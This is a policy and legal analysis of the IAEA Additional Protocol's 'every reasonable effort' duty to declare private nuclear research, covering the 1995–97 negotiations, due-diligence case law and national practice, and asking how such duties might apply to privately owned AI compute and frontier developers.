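# Best-effort declarations of private nuclear research, and whether they could work for private AI developers

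## The Additional Protocol and the ownership of AI compute

The Additional Protocol is an agreement between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep nuclear material out of weapons. It expands what the state must tell the agency about its nuclear activities and where inspectors may go. The state must provide most of this information, but for a small part of it, chiefly research that private companies do without state money or control, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to do so. An international agreement on artificial intelligence would face the same difficulty with private companies on a larger scale, because they own most of the chips that train AI models and build most of the leading models. Whether a best-effort duty could work for AI depends first on what it covers in the protocol, which is less than a quick reading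 suggests.

### Safeguards and Iraq's hidden programme

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. These are accounts, reports and inspections meant to reveal in good time whether anyone has moved nuclear material from civil use towards a bomb. The standard agreement of 1971 covers all nuclear material in the state, but inspectors saw much less in practice. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history from two US national laboratories, describes routine inspections that reached only agreed points inside buildings the state had itself declared. Inspectors could establish that a state's account was correct, in that everything on the list was there, but they had few ways to establish that it was complete.

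Iraq exploited the gap. After the 1991 Gulf War, a Security Council resolution gave IAEA inspectors much wider rights, and they found a large weapons programme they had missed for years. Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at the Tuwaitha research centre. In other buildings on the same site, its scientists had separated plutonium and worked on enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Iraq also had larger plants at undeclared sites around the country.

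Much of this work involved no nuclear material. Workshops machined magnet poles for one enrichment method, and made and balanced rotors for another, the gas centrifuge, which separates isotopes in a fast-spinning cylinder. Rosenthal and colleagues judge that these activities were specialised enough to have pointed to a hidden programme if the IAEA had known about them. Iraq had no duty to report them, because the 1971 agreement applied only to nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. A state could do extensive design work and mechanical testing on a centrifuge without having to tell the agency, as long as no uranium had entered it.

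The IAEA had one stronger power, which was to request a special inspection when ordinary information was insufficient. States had come to see these inspections as confrontational. When the agency demanded one in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and threatened to leave the treaty. Trust & Verify's *Is the Additional Protocol ‘Optional’?* (2011) recounts how experts argued over whether to rely on special inspections anyway or to write standard reporting rules for everyone. The advocates of standard rules won. The IAEA's staff produced a draft in June 1996. A committee open to all member states negotiated the text until April 1997, with private research among the disputed points, and the agency's board approved it that May.

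Each state signs its own Additional Protocol, based on a common model. The treaty tables in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) list 144 states with a Protocol in force at the end of 2025, plus Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt are not on the list, and a state without a Protocol does not have to make declarations under one. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states could choose which measures to accept. Rosenthal and colleagues report that the United States accepted all of them, while China and Russia accepted only those that concern their links with states that have no nuclear weapons.

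### What a declaration is for

A declaration is a formal statement by a state to an international body of what exists or is done on its territory. Under the Protocol, the first is due within 180 days and an update is due by 15 May each year. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explains why the agency wants them. A fuller account of a state's nuclear work makes it harder to hide a secret programme inside the open one and helps the agency plan its inspections. The agency can also compare the account with other evidence, such as purchase records or dust samples. If a state has declared no centrifuge work but a company there is buying centrifuge parts, the agency has reason to ask for an explanation.

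The IAEA treats the declaration as a baseline. Article 4 forbids the agency to verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically". It instead follows up selected places and inconsistencies, where necessary through short-notice visits that the Protocol calls complementary access. The extra information does not by itself establish that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a Protocol in force, and the IAEA concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities.

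### Firm duties and best-effort duties

Suppose a landlord asks a tenant to send two meter readings by Friday, the tenant's own and, if at all possible, the upstairs neighbour's. If the tenant's own reading is missing or wrong on Friday, the tenant has failed, whatever the excuse. Lawyers call this kind of duty an obligation of result. The neighbour's reading is a best-effort duty, which lawyers call an obligation of conduct. A tenant who knocked on three evenings and left a note has met it even without getting a reading, but one who never went upstairs has not.

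Article 2 of the Protocol contains both firm and best-effort requirements. Under Article 2.a, the state "shall provide the Agency with a declaration" covering ten items. Article 2.b lists two items for which the state "shall make every reasonable effort to provide" the information. The table leaves out two firm items that matter little here: operating data that the state and the agency agree on, and officially approved ten-year plans.

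| Item | What the state reports | Does state involvement matter? | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.a.(i) | Nuclear fuel-cycle research without nuclear material, anywhere in the world | Yes: only research with state involvement | Firm |
| 2.a.(iii) | Each building on a nuclear site, its use, and a map | No | Firm |
| 2.a.(iv) | Scale of operations wherever listed manufacturing or construction takes place | No | Firm |
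| 2.a.(v)–(ix) | Uranium and thorium mines, certain materials and waste, exports of listed equipment | No | Firm |
| 2.b.(i) | Research without nuclear material on enrichment, reprocessing or certain waste processing, inside the state | Yes: only research without state involvement | Best-effort |
| 2.b.(ii) | Activities outside a nuclear site that the IAEA thinks may serve it, and who carries them out, on request | No | Best-effort |

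As the table shows, the Protocol accepts a best effort from governments for private research and for the places outside a nuclear site that the IAEA asks about, but not for all private activity. Suppose a private engineering firm has an idea for a better centrifuge. While it designs and tests the machine without uranium or state involvement, its government owes the IAEA a best effort to describe the work. Once the firm starts to manufacture rotor tubes, which are on the Protocol's list, the government must declare the scale of the firm's operations, even if the owners refuse to answer. If the firm brings in uranium, the older safeguards agreement applies, whoever the owner is. The government must also declare private uranium mines and privately owned buildings on nuclear sites.

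The Additional Protocol is lenient about private research both in requiring only "every reasonable effort" to declare it and in the range of subjects it covers. The firm duty in 2.a.(i) covers research on the whole fuel cycle, including reactors and fuel fabrication. The best-effort duty in 2.b.(i) covers only three subjects: enrichment, the reprocessing of spent fuel to recover plutonium or uranium, and the processing of waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233. Neither clause covers a private company that designs a new reactor on paper with no state involvement, and neither covers basic science.

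Which duty applies therefore depends on what counts as state involvement. Kerr and Nikitin (2017), in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, a memorandum for the US Congress, summarise the test as "government-controlled" research. The Protocol's text is broader, covering work "funded, specifically authorized or controlled by, or carried out on behalf of" the state. The IAEA's guidelines give ownership, funding, administrative control and licensing as examples. One of their sample entries is a privately funded study of laser enrichment in a government laboratory, which they place under the firm duty. The guidelines do not bind states, and an ordinary business licence would presumably not amount to specific authorisation. But on the agency's reading, if a government licenses a particular line of private research, that research falls under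 the firm duty instead of the best-effort clause.

The IAEA explains that the duty is lighter because it does not ask states for information that may be out of their reach. The duty is still mandatory. States "shall make every reasonable effort" to provide the information, and the private-research declaration has the same 180-day deadline as the others. The phrase "every reasonable effort" also appears in the articles on inspector access, for cases where a state cannot give inspectors access.

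An omission from a declaration is less informative when the duty to declare is only best-effort. If a state lists no centrifuge manufacturer under 2.a.(iv), it has in effect told the agency that none exists, and it is in breach if one does. If it lists no private enrichment research under 2.b.(i), there may be none, or the government may have looked properly and missed it. Iraq had shown that safeguards were weakest at ensuring complete declarations, which is also what a best-effort duty is least able to do.

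### Who owns AI compute and who builds the models

AI compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. Governments once owned the biggest installations. In 2019 the leading one was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with about 28,000 chips. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which the AI company xAI had built with 200,000 chips at an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. Colossus drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the source for both descriptions, also reports that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, so the Colossus figures will have quickly become outdated.

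In their data, companies owned less than 40 per cent of AI supercomputer performance in 2019 and about 80 per cent in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent. The rest is mixed, a category for systems with both public and private owners, and for private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

These percentages come from a partial count. Pilz and colleagues searched public sources for single-campus systems with at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading system at the time, and they estimate that they covered 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. They found about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Governments publicise their machines more readily than companies do, which suggests that the true private share is higher. However, ownership is a narrower test of state involvement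 than the Protocol's. The dataset counts a company's cluster as private even if a tenth of its money comes from the state, whereas Article 2.a.(i) sets no minimum for state funding.

More recent estimates start from chip sales, so they do not depend on anyone announcing a data centre. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The total private share is at least 71 per cent, since the rest includes many smaller cloud companies as well as national laboratories. The rest also includes what the chip maker Nvidia calls sovereign AI, projects that governments outside the United States support or facilitate. These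 projects made up around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and Epoch AI believes that companies own most of the chips involved. Some of those company-owned chips might well count as state-linked under the Protocol's test.

Pilz and colleagues place about 75 per cent of the computing performance they recorded in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Epoch AI attributes only a little over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 to Chinese companies. Pilz and colleagues sort known clusters by location, whereas Epoch sorts chips by the buyer's home country and does not track where they end up. Epoch's estimate also leaves out smuggled chips and foreign capacity that Chinese companies rent. It covers companies based in China and does not imply state ownership. On either count the United States is far ahead, and both countries belong to the small group of states that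 could choose which of the Protocol's measures to accept.

Most notable AI models also come from companies, though the available figure is rough. Pilz and colleagues report that American companies had a part in 338 (71 per cent) of the 476 notable models Epoch AI had recorded by early 2025, and had trained 18 of the 25 largest by computation. Counting models from Chinese and European companies would raise the industry share. The 338 include some models developed jointly with universities or others.

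If negotiators applied the Protocol's research test to AI unchanged, most frontier work would fall under the best-effort duty, which the drafters in 1997 applied to two items out of twelve. But negotiators could set different duties for compute and research. A data centre that draws as much power as a city is more like a centrifuge factory than a research project, and the Protocol's rules for factories apply regardless of who owns them.

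Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, appear to use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five of them were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. The ranges are wide; DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The central estimates add up to about 6 million. Epoch AI also estimates that Google owns the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, about a quarter of the world total. That implies a world total of roughly 20 million, of which the five developers were using about three tenths. Much of the rest serves other cloud customers or runs advertising and recommendation systems, and a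 declaration of all large data centres would include it.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others, and SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A government that asked only the owners would learn how many chips there are and who rents them, but might not learn what those companies were training.

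## How the private-research clause was negotiated, 1995–1997

The governments negotiating the Additional Protocol had to decide what to promise about information held by private companies, which many of them had no legal power to demand. Several wanted an exception wherever national law prevented them from providing it. They eventually agreed to a best-effort duty for a small part of the information. A court interpreting "every reasonable effort" could use the record of these talks, including the alternatives the governments rejected.

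Rosenthal and colleagues use the official minutes to trace the talks proposal by proposal. Their history may favour the American view, because the US Department of Energy paid for it and the United States was a leading party to the negotiation. *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), a post on the legal blog Arms Control Law, praises the history for including statements from a wide range of states, since some such histories give only one party's opinion. But the blogger had read only part of it and was citing it in a dispute about a different point.

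### The first three drafts

The IAEA's Secretariat, its permanent staff, wrote the first three drafts. Draft 1 covered research on any part of the nuclear fuel cycle that involved no nuclear material, wherever it took place and whoever paid for it. A state would have to describe this research "to the extent known" to it. On an ordinary reading, this means a government must report what it already knows but need not look for more.

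Germany still saw a problem with the plans when the IAEA's board discussed them in December 1995. Its delegate said that much nuclear research was done by "a multitude of individual bodies in industry and science", not by a central authority. These bodies had to obey general laws, but most of their projects needed no registration or licence, and many were under no government guidance. Germany asked the Secretariat to distinguish information that a state always had to supply from information that it had to supply only if it knew it.

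Governments had not faced this difficulty under the older safeguards agreement because they already regulated the companies it affected, as Rosenthal and colleagues explain. But an engineering firm that spins empty centrifuge rotors on a test bench may never deal with a nuclear regulator.

According to the IAEA, the board asked the Secretariat in March 1996 to prepare a formal text for June that took account of all the comments. In that text, Draft 3, the Secretariat sorted research by sensitivity. A state would report research on reactors, fuel fabrication and other less sensitive subjects only if the state owned, funded or authorised it. It would report all research, including private work, on enrichment, reprocessing and the treatment of waste containing nuclear material.

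This removed most private research from the Protocol, and no later draft restored it. On the three sensitive subjects, however, the Secretariat had made the duty stricter by dropping the words "to the extent known". A government would now have to describe private enrichment research to the IAEA even if it did not know the research existed.

Japan objected at the board's June meeting. It said that states usually could not obtain such information from private companies and could not guarantee that what they did obtain was correct. It proposed that states make all reasonable endeavours to supply the information within their existing laws and regulations. Canada also reported difficulty supplying information on research that involved no nuclear material.

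### The proposal to make declarations subject to national law

Committee 24, which negotiated the final text, first met in July 1996. According to *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, a paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory, the talks went quickly because the Secretariat had supplied a fairly complete draft. The status of national law was among the more complex issues.

Germany proposed in July that a state's duty to provide information be subject to the laws in force there. Belgium suggested "subject to its national laws" or "in accordance with its constitution". Algeria, Argentina and Egypt submitted similar wording after the meeting. These proposals concerned the opening words of what became Article 2.a, so they would have qualified every item in it, including declarations of mines and nuclear sites.

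The Secretariat replied that such a clause would leave a state free to pass laws that neutralised the Protocol. A parliament could pass a strict secrecy law for nuclear companies, and the government could then cite that law as its reason for declaring nothing, while still complying with the treaty.

In October the Secretariat restated the objection as two principles of international law: a state that joins a treaty commits to bringing its own law into line with it, and cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking it. Australia made much the same argument about inspectors' access, with support from the United States, France and others. Spain, supported by Japan, accepted that international law prevailed over domestic law but considered parts of the draft unacceptable because they conflicted with constitutional rules on private property. It wanted a strict rule for installations under state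 control and a "best efforts" rule for non-nuclear activities outside state control. The committee later divided research in a similar way.

Rosenthal and colleagues write that the committee faced a choice between accepting a protocol much less able to strengthen safeguards and requiring "a substantial expansion of a state's legislation controlling activities in the private sector". Under a firm duty with no exception for national law, governments would have needed legal powers over laboratories and workshops that they had never regulated as nuclear businesses. Rosenthal and colleagues judge that the committee found compromises that avoided both extremes.

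Some delegations tried to narrow the subject matter instead. Egypt and Slovakia proposed deleting all reporting of research that involved no nuclear material. Argentina wanted to limit the reports on private research to enrichment and reprocessing. Germany proposed a similar limit but included the recovery of nuclear material from waste.

### Private research moves to Article 2.b

Japan suggested a separate paragraph for private research on the sensitive subjects, under which a state "shall make every reasonable effort" to provide the information. The Secretariat had already used this wording in the draft for activities outside a nuclear site that might serve the site, the item that became Article 2.b.(ii).

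In October Germany argued that states should report automatically only on research with government involvement. It wanted private research treated like activities near sites, which states would report only when the IAEA asked. The committee accepted Germany's premise that general rules, such as those on industrial safety, did not give a government enough authority to obtain the information. But the United States and most other speakers opposed treating private research this way.

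The committee's chairman made the change anyway. In Draft 4, which he issued after the October meetings, he moved all private research from Article 2.a.(i) to a new Article 2.b.(i), which required states to make every reasonable effort to declare it. Germany obtained the lighter duty, but states still had to report without waiting for a request from the IAEA. No one objected when the committee met in January 1997.

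Other parts of the October debate help explain why the opposition faded. Canada had said the text needed no reference to constitutional obligations if a state only had to make every reasonable effort. Britain had said the same approach, for both information and access, could satisfy delegations worried about their constitutions. Brazil and Argentina had made a similar point about access. Opponents of a general exception for national law could hope to defeat it by conceding a best-effort duty for private research.

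In January Algeria again proposed that Article 2.a should take each state's legislation into account. Germany, which had asked for such a limit in July, now answered that most countries would have to adapt their legislation to the Protocol and "not the other way around". According to Rosenthal and colleagues, a general limit lost support because private research, the main concern of the states that had raised the issue, had been removed from Article 2.a.

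The committee also rejected a broader exception in the preamble. Egypt had proposed a paragraph on existing constitutional obligations and "the demands of sovereignty". Six states asked to keep it and seventeen, including Germany, asked to delete it. Those in favour of deletion argued that a state exercises its sovereignty when it accepts a treaty obligation. The committee did accept Germany's proposal that the IAEA must respect "the rights of individuals".

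The lighter duty for private research was one of several concessions to industry. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, it was critical to the outcome that governments worried about the cost to companies found common ground with those that wanted a stronger IAEA. The agency had once proposed that states report both exports and imports of nuclear equipment and that it verify them, but the Protocol requires routine reports of exports only, with no systematic verification. Its equipment lists also leave out dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

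### Mexico's objection

The committee also had its main exchange on what the new duty meant at the January meetings. Britain asked for a shared understanding that "every reasonable effort" was a serious obligation. Mexico opposed the phrase as too imprecise and said it might well create loopholes. The chairman defended it on the understanding that it implied a very serious effort. The committee kept the wording, and Rosenthal and colleagues record no further comments on it under this clause.

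Mexico had identified a real weakness. Article 2.b does not list the steps a government must take or require it to describe the steps it took. The chairman's assurance is in the committee's minutes but not in the treaty, so a state that joined the Protocol later could read the text without learning of it.

The committee discussed the phrase again when it considered inspectors' access. If a state could not admit inspectors to a place that held no nuclear material, the chairman's draft required it to take "all possible measures" to satisfy the IAEA in some other way. Germany proposed "every reasonable effort" instead. Australia preferred the original words, but the United States, Greece, the Netherlands and Austria accepted the change because "every reasonable effort" carried considerable weight in legal usage. The chairman concluded that the committee recognised the phrase as a serious obligation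 and that the Protocol should use it consistently.

This second exchange makes Britain's reading of Article 2.b more credible, because several governments endorsed it and the chairman wanted one standard throughout. It also suggests an upper limit on what states had to do. The committee had the phrase "all possible measures" in front of it and chose "every reasonable effort" instead, so it presumably meant to ask for somewhat less.

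In January the chairman also agreed with Britain that the firm duty in Article 2.a.(i) included all research linked in any way to the state. The adopted text is a little narrower, because "authorized" in Draft 4 became "specifically authorized".

### What a court would expect of a government

The IAEA's board would probably be the first to judge a government's effort. Under the safeguards agreement, the board can call on a state to act and can report non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The agreement also lets a state take a dispute to arbitration. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that these provisions apply to the Protocol too.

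An arbitral tribunal would start from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the International Court of Justice applies as general law. It would read the treaty's words in their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and consider later practice that shows the parties agree on a meaning. It could then use the negotiating record to confirm its reading or settle an ambiguity. The word "every" makes a token inquiry hard to defend, and "reasonable" excludes measures out of proportion to what they might reveal.

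The tribunal could also look at how courts have treated similar duties elsewhere. An important example is *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea on mining the deep seabed outside any country's jurisdiction. A private company may explore there only if a state sponsors it, and the sponsor has a responsibility "to ensure" that the company follows the rules.

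The chamber held that the sponsoring state owes a duty of due diligence, which requires it "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost", but not to guarantee the company's behaviour. If the company breaks the rules, the state is liable only if it failed in that duty. The chamber presented this as a middle course, because it thought it unreasonable to blame a state for every private violation but unsatisfactory to treat private conduct as outside the state's responsibility.

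According to the chamber, due diligence in this sense requires a sponsoring state to adopt laws and regulations, back them with administrative measures where necessary, and keep them in force for as long as the company's contract lasts. The state must make the company's obligations enforceable and review its measures to see that they meet current standards. It may also need active supervision and penalties.

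The chamber held that a state could not meet its duty merely by signing a contract with the company, because the contract might be secret and other states could not easily check whether the sponsoring state had met that duty. The same objection would apply to a government that cited a private understanding with its nuclear companies as proof that it had made a reasonable effort to learn about their research.

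The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in its advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025. States must prevent significant harm to the climate by using "all means reasonably available to them", an expression close to the Protocol's. They must have appropriate rules, enforce them with some vigilance and exercise administrative control. *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations*, by the law firm Freshfields, summarises the duty as including regulation of private actors.

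The court warned against treating a duty of conduct as optional or necessarily less demanding. The seabed chamber added that, under customary international law, a state can be responsible for a breach that caused no material damage. If that rule applied to the Protocol, a government that never asked about private enrichment research would be in breach even if no such research existed.

### How the standard changes with risk

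Both courts expect stricter diligence where the danger is greater. The seabed chamber observed that prospecting for minerals is generally less risky than exploration, which is less risky than extraction. A sponsor must also act on plausible signs of danger before the science is settled. The standard can rise as knowledge and technology improve.

The International Court of Justice described the standard for climate harm as "stringent" because the danger is general, urgent and well established, but what each state must do still depends on its circumstances and capabilities. The seabed chamber, by contrast, held that the general duty to supervise a company was the same for rich and poor sponsors, although a state's capabilities could affect how much precaution it had to take. The chamber feared that companies would otherwise set up in countries with light supervision, which it called sponsoring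 states "of convenience".

If the same approach governs Article 2.b, a government would have to do more about a private company testing centrifuges than about a desk study of waste treatment. It would also have to react to warning signs. Suppose a company publishes a patent application for an enrichment method and advertises for engineers to build a prototype. A government that had seen both and sent no inquiry would struggle to show a reasonable effort, even if one letter a year had been enough without such evidence. An annual letter that was adequate in 1997 might also be inadequate now that officials can search patents and company records online.

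### How far the rulings apply to private nuclear research

*From the Depths* (French 2011) argues that the seabed opinion has wider relevance for environmental law and general international law. The climate opinion partly supports this view, since in it the International Court of Justice applied due diligence under customary law as well as under treaties. But advisory opinions do not bind states directly, and Article 2.b differs from the seabed rules in ways that would matter to a tribunal.

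The main difference is sponsorship. The seabed chamber stressed that no state has to sponsor a company and that sponsorship requires a specific decision. A sponsoring government therefore knows the company's name and plans, and can withhold its support until the company accepts conditions. Research under Article 2.b.(i) has no such link to the state, and the government may not know that it exists. The government has to find the researchers before it can supervise or question them. The seabed opinion gives little guidance on how hard a state must search.

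A government also could not simply copy the seabed model, because approving each enrichment project would mean specifically authorising it, which triggers the firm duty. A law that only required companies to report their research would presumably not trigger that duty, because the government would not be deciding whether the research could go ahead.

The treaties also differ in wording. The Law of the Sea Convention expressly calls for "laws and regulations" and "administrative measures", and the chamber relied on those words when it held that a contract was not enough. Article 2.b contains nothing similar. The climate opinion partly fills the gap, because the court treated appropriate rules and their enforcement as part of due diligence in general. But the court was discussing a duty to prevent serious harm, while Article 2.b is a duty to supply information, and one missed declaration does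 not harm anyone directly.

In the same climate opinion, the court classified duties to supply information differently. The UN climate convention requires states to publish national inventories of their greenhouse gas emissions and report on how they carry out the treaty. The court held that these are obligations of result, even though much of the underlying activity takes place in private factories and power stations. A reporting duty therefore does not become a best-effort one just because the source is privately owned. The drafters of the Protocol chose a best-effort duty for two items, and a tribunal should not read Article 2.b as if they had written "shall provide".

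The rulings are therefore most useful for defining the duty in general terms. A tribunal could conclude from them that a government is judged on its own conduct, that a formal gesture is not enough, and that the required effort increases with the danger. It would have less basis for requiring the full system of supervision that the seabed chamber expected of sponsoring states.

### Whether a state may plead gaps in its own law

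The hardest case is a government that asked a company about its research, received no answer and had no legal power to demand one. Whether the government is in breach depends on whether "every reasonable effort" includes passing a law that requires companies to answer.

There is good evidence that the required effort includes passing new laws. The committee refused to make the reporting duties subject to national law. Japan's first proposal had tied the effort to "existing laws and regulations", and the adopted clause contains no such limit. Passing a law is reasonably within almost any government's power. The same negotiators accepted a firm duty to report the scale of private centrifuge manufacturing, which many states could presumably meet only with a new reporting law. Adding a few questions about research to that law would be a small step.

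A government could reply that the committee created the best-effort clause for states without compulsory powers. The committee had accepted Germany's point that ordinary regulation did not give officials access to this information, and it wanted to avoid a large expansion of state control over private business. If every state had to acquire compulsory powers anyway, the clause would have spared governments much less than they believed. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that states must enact whatever legislation they need to meet their information duties. But they state this after listing the two best-effort items as exceptions, and it is unclear whether they meant the conclusion to cover those items.

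The case for a modest reporting law seems stronger. The committee worried about rules that would bring a wide range of private activity under government control. A law that obliges companies to answer questions about enrichment, reprocessing or waste processing affects few of them and leaves them free to do the research. A tribunal that required such a law would not be imposing the extreme that the committee avoided, though it would come close if it required licences for all private nuclear research.

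A constitution could still affect which measures are reasonable. The seabed chamber allowed each state to choose measures that suit its legal system, as long as the choice is reasonable and made in good faith. A government whose courts forbid searches without a warrant could rely on written declarations and fines for false answers, but it could not use that ban as a reason not to ask for information at all.

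Suppose several governments each fail to declare the same kind of secret private centrifuge project. A government that had made no inquiries would be in breach. One that had enforced a reporting law, checked patents and followed up leads would very probably have met its duty. It is uncertain whether a government would have met its duty if it wrote to every company it could identify and accepted silence because it had no power to compel an answer. In our view it should have sought that power, but a tribunal could reasonably disagree, especially if the company had given no earlier sign of working on enrichment.

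## How states collect declarations from private nuclear researchers

The Additional Protocol binds governments, so a private laboratory has no direct obligation to the IAEA. Each government has to decide how it will learn about the laboratory's work and what it will do if the laboratory does not answer. Britain and the United States have passed laws that require private researchers to report their work, even though the two governments owe the IAEA only a best effort.

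The IAEA guidelines use an invented country, Ruritania, to show what a government has to send. A private company there, Central Laser Research, is developing lasers to enrich uranium. The project involves no nuclear material and the state has no part in it, so Ruritania must make every reasonable effort to declare it under Article 2.b.(i).

### Deciding whether research is declarable

The Protocol excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research", which can be hard to distinguish from development. The IAEA suggests asking whether the research would have a direct application if it succeeded, and whether that application would relate directly, at least in part, to the development of one of the listed nuclear processes. The research is declarable only if both answers are yes.

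Central Laser Research is working on a method that heats uranium into a vapour and shines laser light through it. At the right frequencies, atoms of uranium-235 absorb the light and become electrically charged, so a charged plate can collect them while the heavier atoms drift past. The company is looking for the best frequencies in order to enrich uranium, so both answers are yes, even though the work may sound like basic physics. A physicist who measured the same frequencies only to understand the uranium atom would have nothing to declare.

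In an example from the IAEA, a state should report measurements of chemical reaction rates if they will help develop a way to reprocess spent fuel, but need not if the aim is to recover a medical isotope. States should also report computer simulations and feasibility studies, even if nobody builds anything. The same applies to research on the safe operation of a listed process, such as designing equipment to prevent an accidental chain reaction, but not to studies of health or environmental effects.

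Whether research is declarable depends on what the researchers intend, which officials cannot always tell from the equipment. A company that develops a tunable laser for hospitals has nothing to declare. If it later adapts the same laser for enrichment, the new work is declarable, even though the workshop may look the same. The government depends on the company to report the change, or on outside signs such as a patent application.

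### What the declaration contains

The IAEA asks for a general description of each project, not technical details. It needs an exact location in case inspectors decide to visit, so each entry must give the organisation's name and full address, with map coordinates if the address is ambiguous. A project at two laboratories requires two entries.

The description should cover the project's title and number, the work, its objectives and progress so far. It should state the intended use if that is not obvious, and name any private sponsor and any partner organisation abroad. The IAEA also likes to know in advance if a company will want to restrict what inspectors see.

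Central Laser Research's entry is a few lines long. It gives the company's address in the town of Pointsmore and a project number, CSR-267. It mentions the new lasers, the search for the best frequencies and a feasibility assessment that should end in 2003. The IAEA would not learn how powerful the lasers are or how well they work. But if another country reported that it had exported enrichment equipment to Pointsmore, the agency would already know of a possible buyer.

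Ruritania's Protocol entered into force on 30 April 2001, so its first declarations on research were due 180 days later, on 27 October. The declaration that included Central Laser Research was dated 14 October. The first annual update was due on 15 May 2002, and in it Ruritania wrote that nothing had changed in private research. A government that finds no private research to declare writes "Nothing to Declare".

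If an update does not mention an earlier entry, the IAEA assumes the entry is still valid. When a project stops, the government should report it one last time as terminated. If a company expands or abandons its work without telling the government, an outdated entry can therefore stay in the IAEA's files for years.

The annual cycle also causes delay. Each update covers the previous calendar year, so a project that begins in January 2026 need not appear in a declaration until May 2027.

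### Where state involvement begins

Ruritania declares a second laser project that resembles Central Laser Research's. The researchers are studying whether a laser method developed for other elements would also work for uranium, and are assessing two commercially available laser systems. A private sponsor is paying for the study, but the researchers work at the Advanced Projects Agency, a government laboratory, so the IAEA places the study under Article 2.a.(i).

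Ruritania has a firm duty to declare it, because a government can be expected to know what happens in its own laboratory.

The sample entries show how the IAEA sorts projects by their link to the state.

| Sample project | Link to the state | Duty to declare |
|---|---|---|
| New lasers for uranium enrichment at Central Laser Research | None | Best-effort |
| Privately funded study of laser enrichment at the Advanced Projects Agency | The state runs the laboratory | Firm |
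| University computer model of reactor fuel, with private utilities and a ministry as sponsors | The state is one of the sponsors | Firm |
| University design study of new ways to reprocess spent fuel | None mentioned | Best-effort |

The two university projects take place at the same institution. The reactor model falls under the firm duty because a ministry sponsors it, even though private utilities do too. The IAEA does not specify whether the university is public, which matters because many governments pay for university buildings and salaries. The IAEA's classification of the reprocessing study suggests that such general support might not be enough to trigger the firm duty, but the guidelines do not settle the point. The IAEA accepts that the boundary is sometimes difficult to draw and advises governments to consult it about individual cases.

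The IAEA also treats licensing as state involvement, so a company's project can count as having state involvement without any public money. If Ruritania began to require a licence to develop enrichment lasers and Central Laser Research obtained one, Ruritania would have a firm duty to declare the project, rather than a best-effort one, even though the research, owners and funding had not changed.

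British officials interpret government involvement in research broadly. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)'s *Guidelines for the preparation and submission of declarations pursuant to article 2* (2025) include indirect authorisation, such as any relevant work on a site that ONR licenses. ONR also treats funding as indirect if it comes through a research council or a state-owned body. It counts work funded by Urenco, an enrichment company partly owned by the British government, as government-funded or government-controlled.

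Licensing also widens the range of research subjects that must be declared, because the firm duty covers the whole fuel cycle. A private company that designs a reactor in an ordinary office may have nothing to declare, but the same work on a licensed nuclear site would have to be declared. Britain would require this only if the work also had a link to a country without nuclear weapons.

One reasonable objection to ONR's reading is that the treaty refers to research the state has "specifically authorized", and the negotiators added "specifically" late in the talks. A site licence permits a company to run a nuclear site, but the regulator may never have considered the particular research project. A licence for that project would fit the treaty's wording much better. Neither the IAEA's guidelines nor ONR's are binding on other states, so another government could adopt the narrower reading.

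The broad reading fits the reason for the lighter duty, which was that governments might not know about private research. A regulator that licenses a site can easily ask what happens there. But the rule also rewards governments that regulate less. A state that licenses enrichment research must give the IAEA a complete list of it, while a state that doesn't license it must only make a reasonable effort to find it. An AI agreement that copied this test would likewise put the heavier duty on any country that licensed AI development.

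### British law

The British government has promised the IAEA less than the model Protocol requires. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2018) covers private research only if it is done in co-operation with a country without nuclear weapons or is otherwise relevant to one. Britain has nuclear weapons, so the aim is to help the IAEA detect secret work elsewhere. If Central Laser Research were British and worked alone on a project relevant only to Britain, the government would not have to declare it. The British text also leaves out the clause that lets the IAEA ask about activities near a nuclear site.

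The model clause covers only research without nuclear material, because the older safeguards agreement deals with the rest. The British clause is wider and also covers research with nuclear material. In ONR's version of the sample entry, for example, Central Laser Research has gram quantities of natural uranium, as well as a foreign partner, the National Enrichment Corporation of Pangea.

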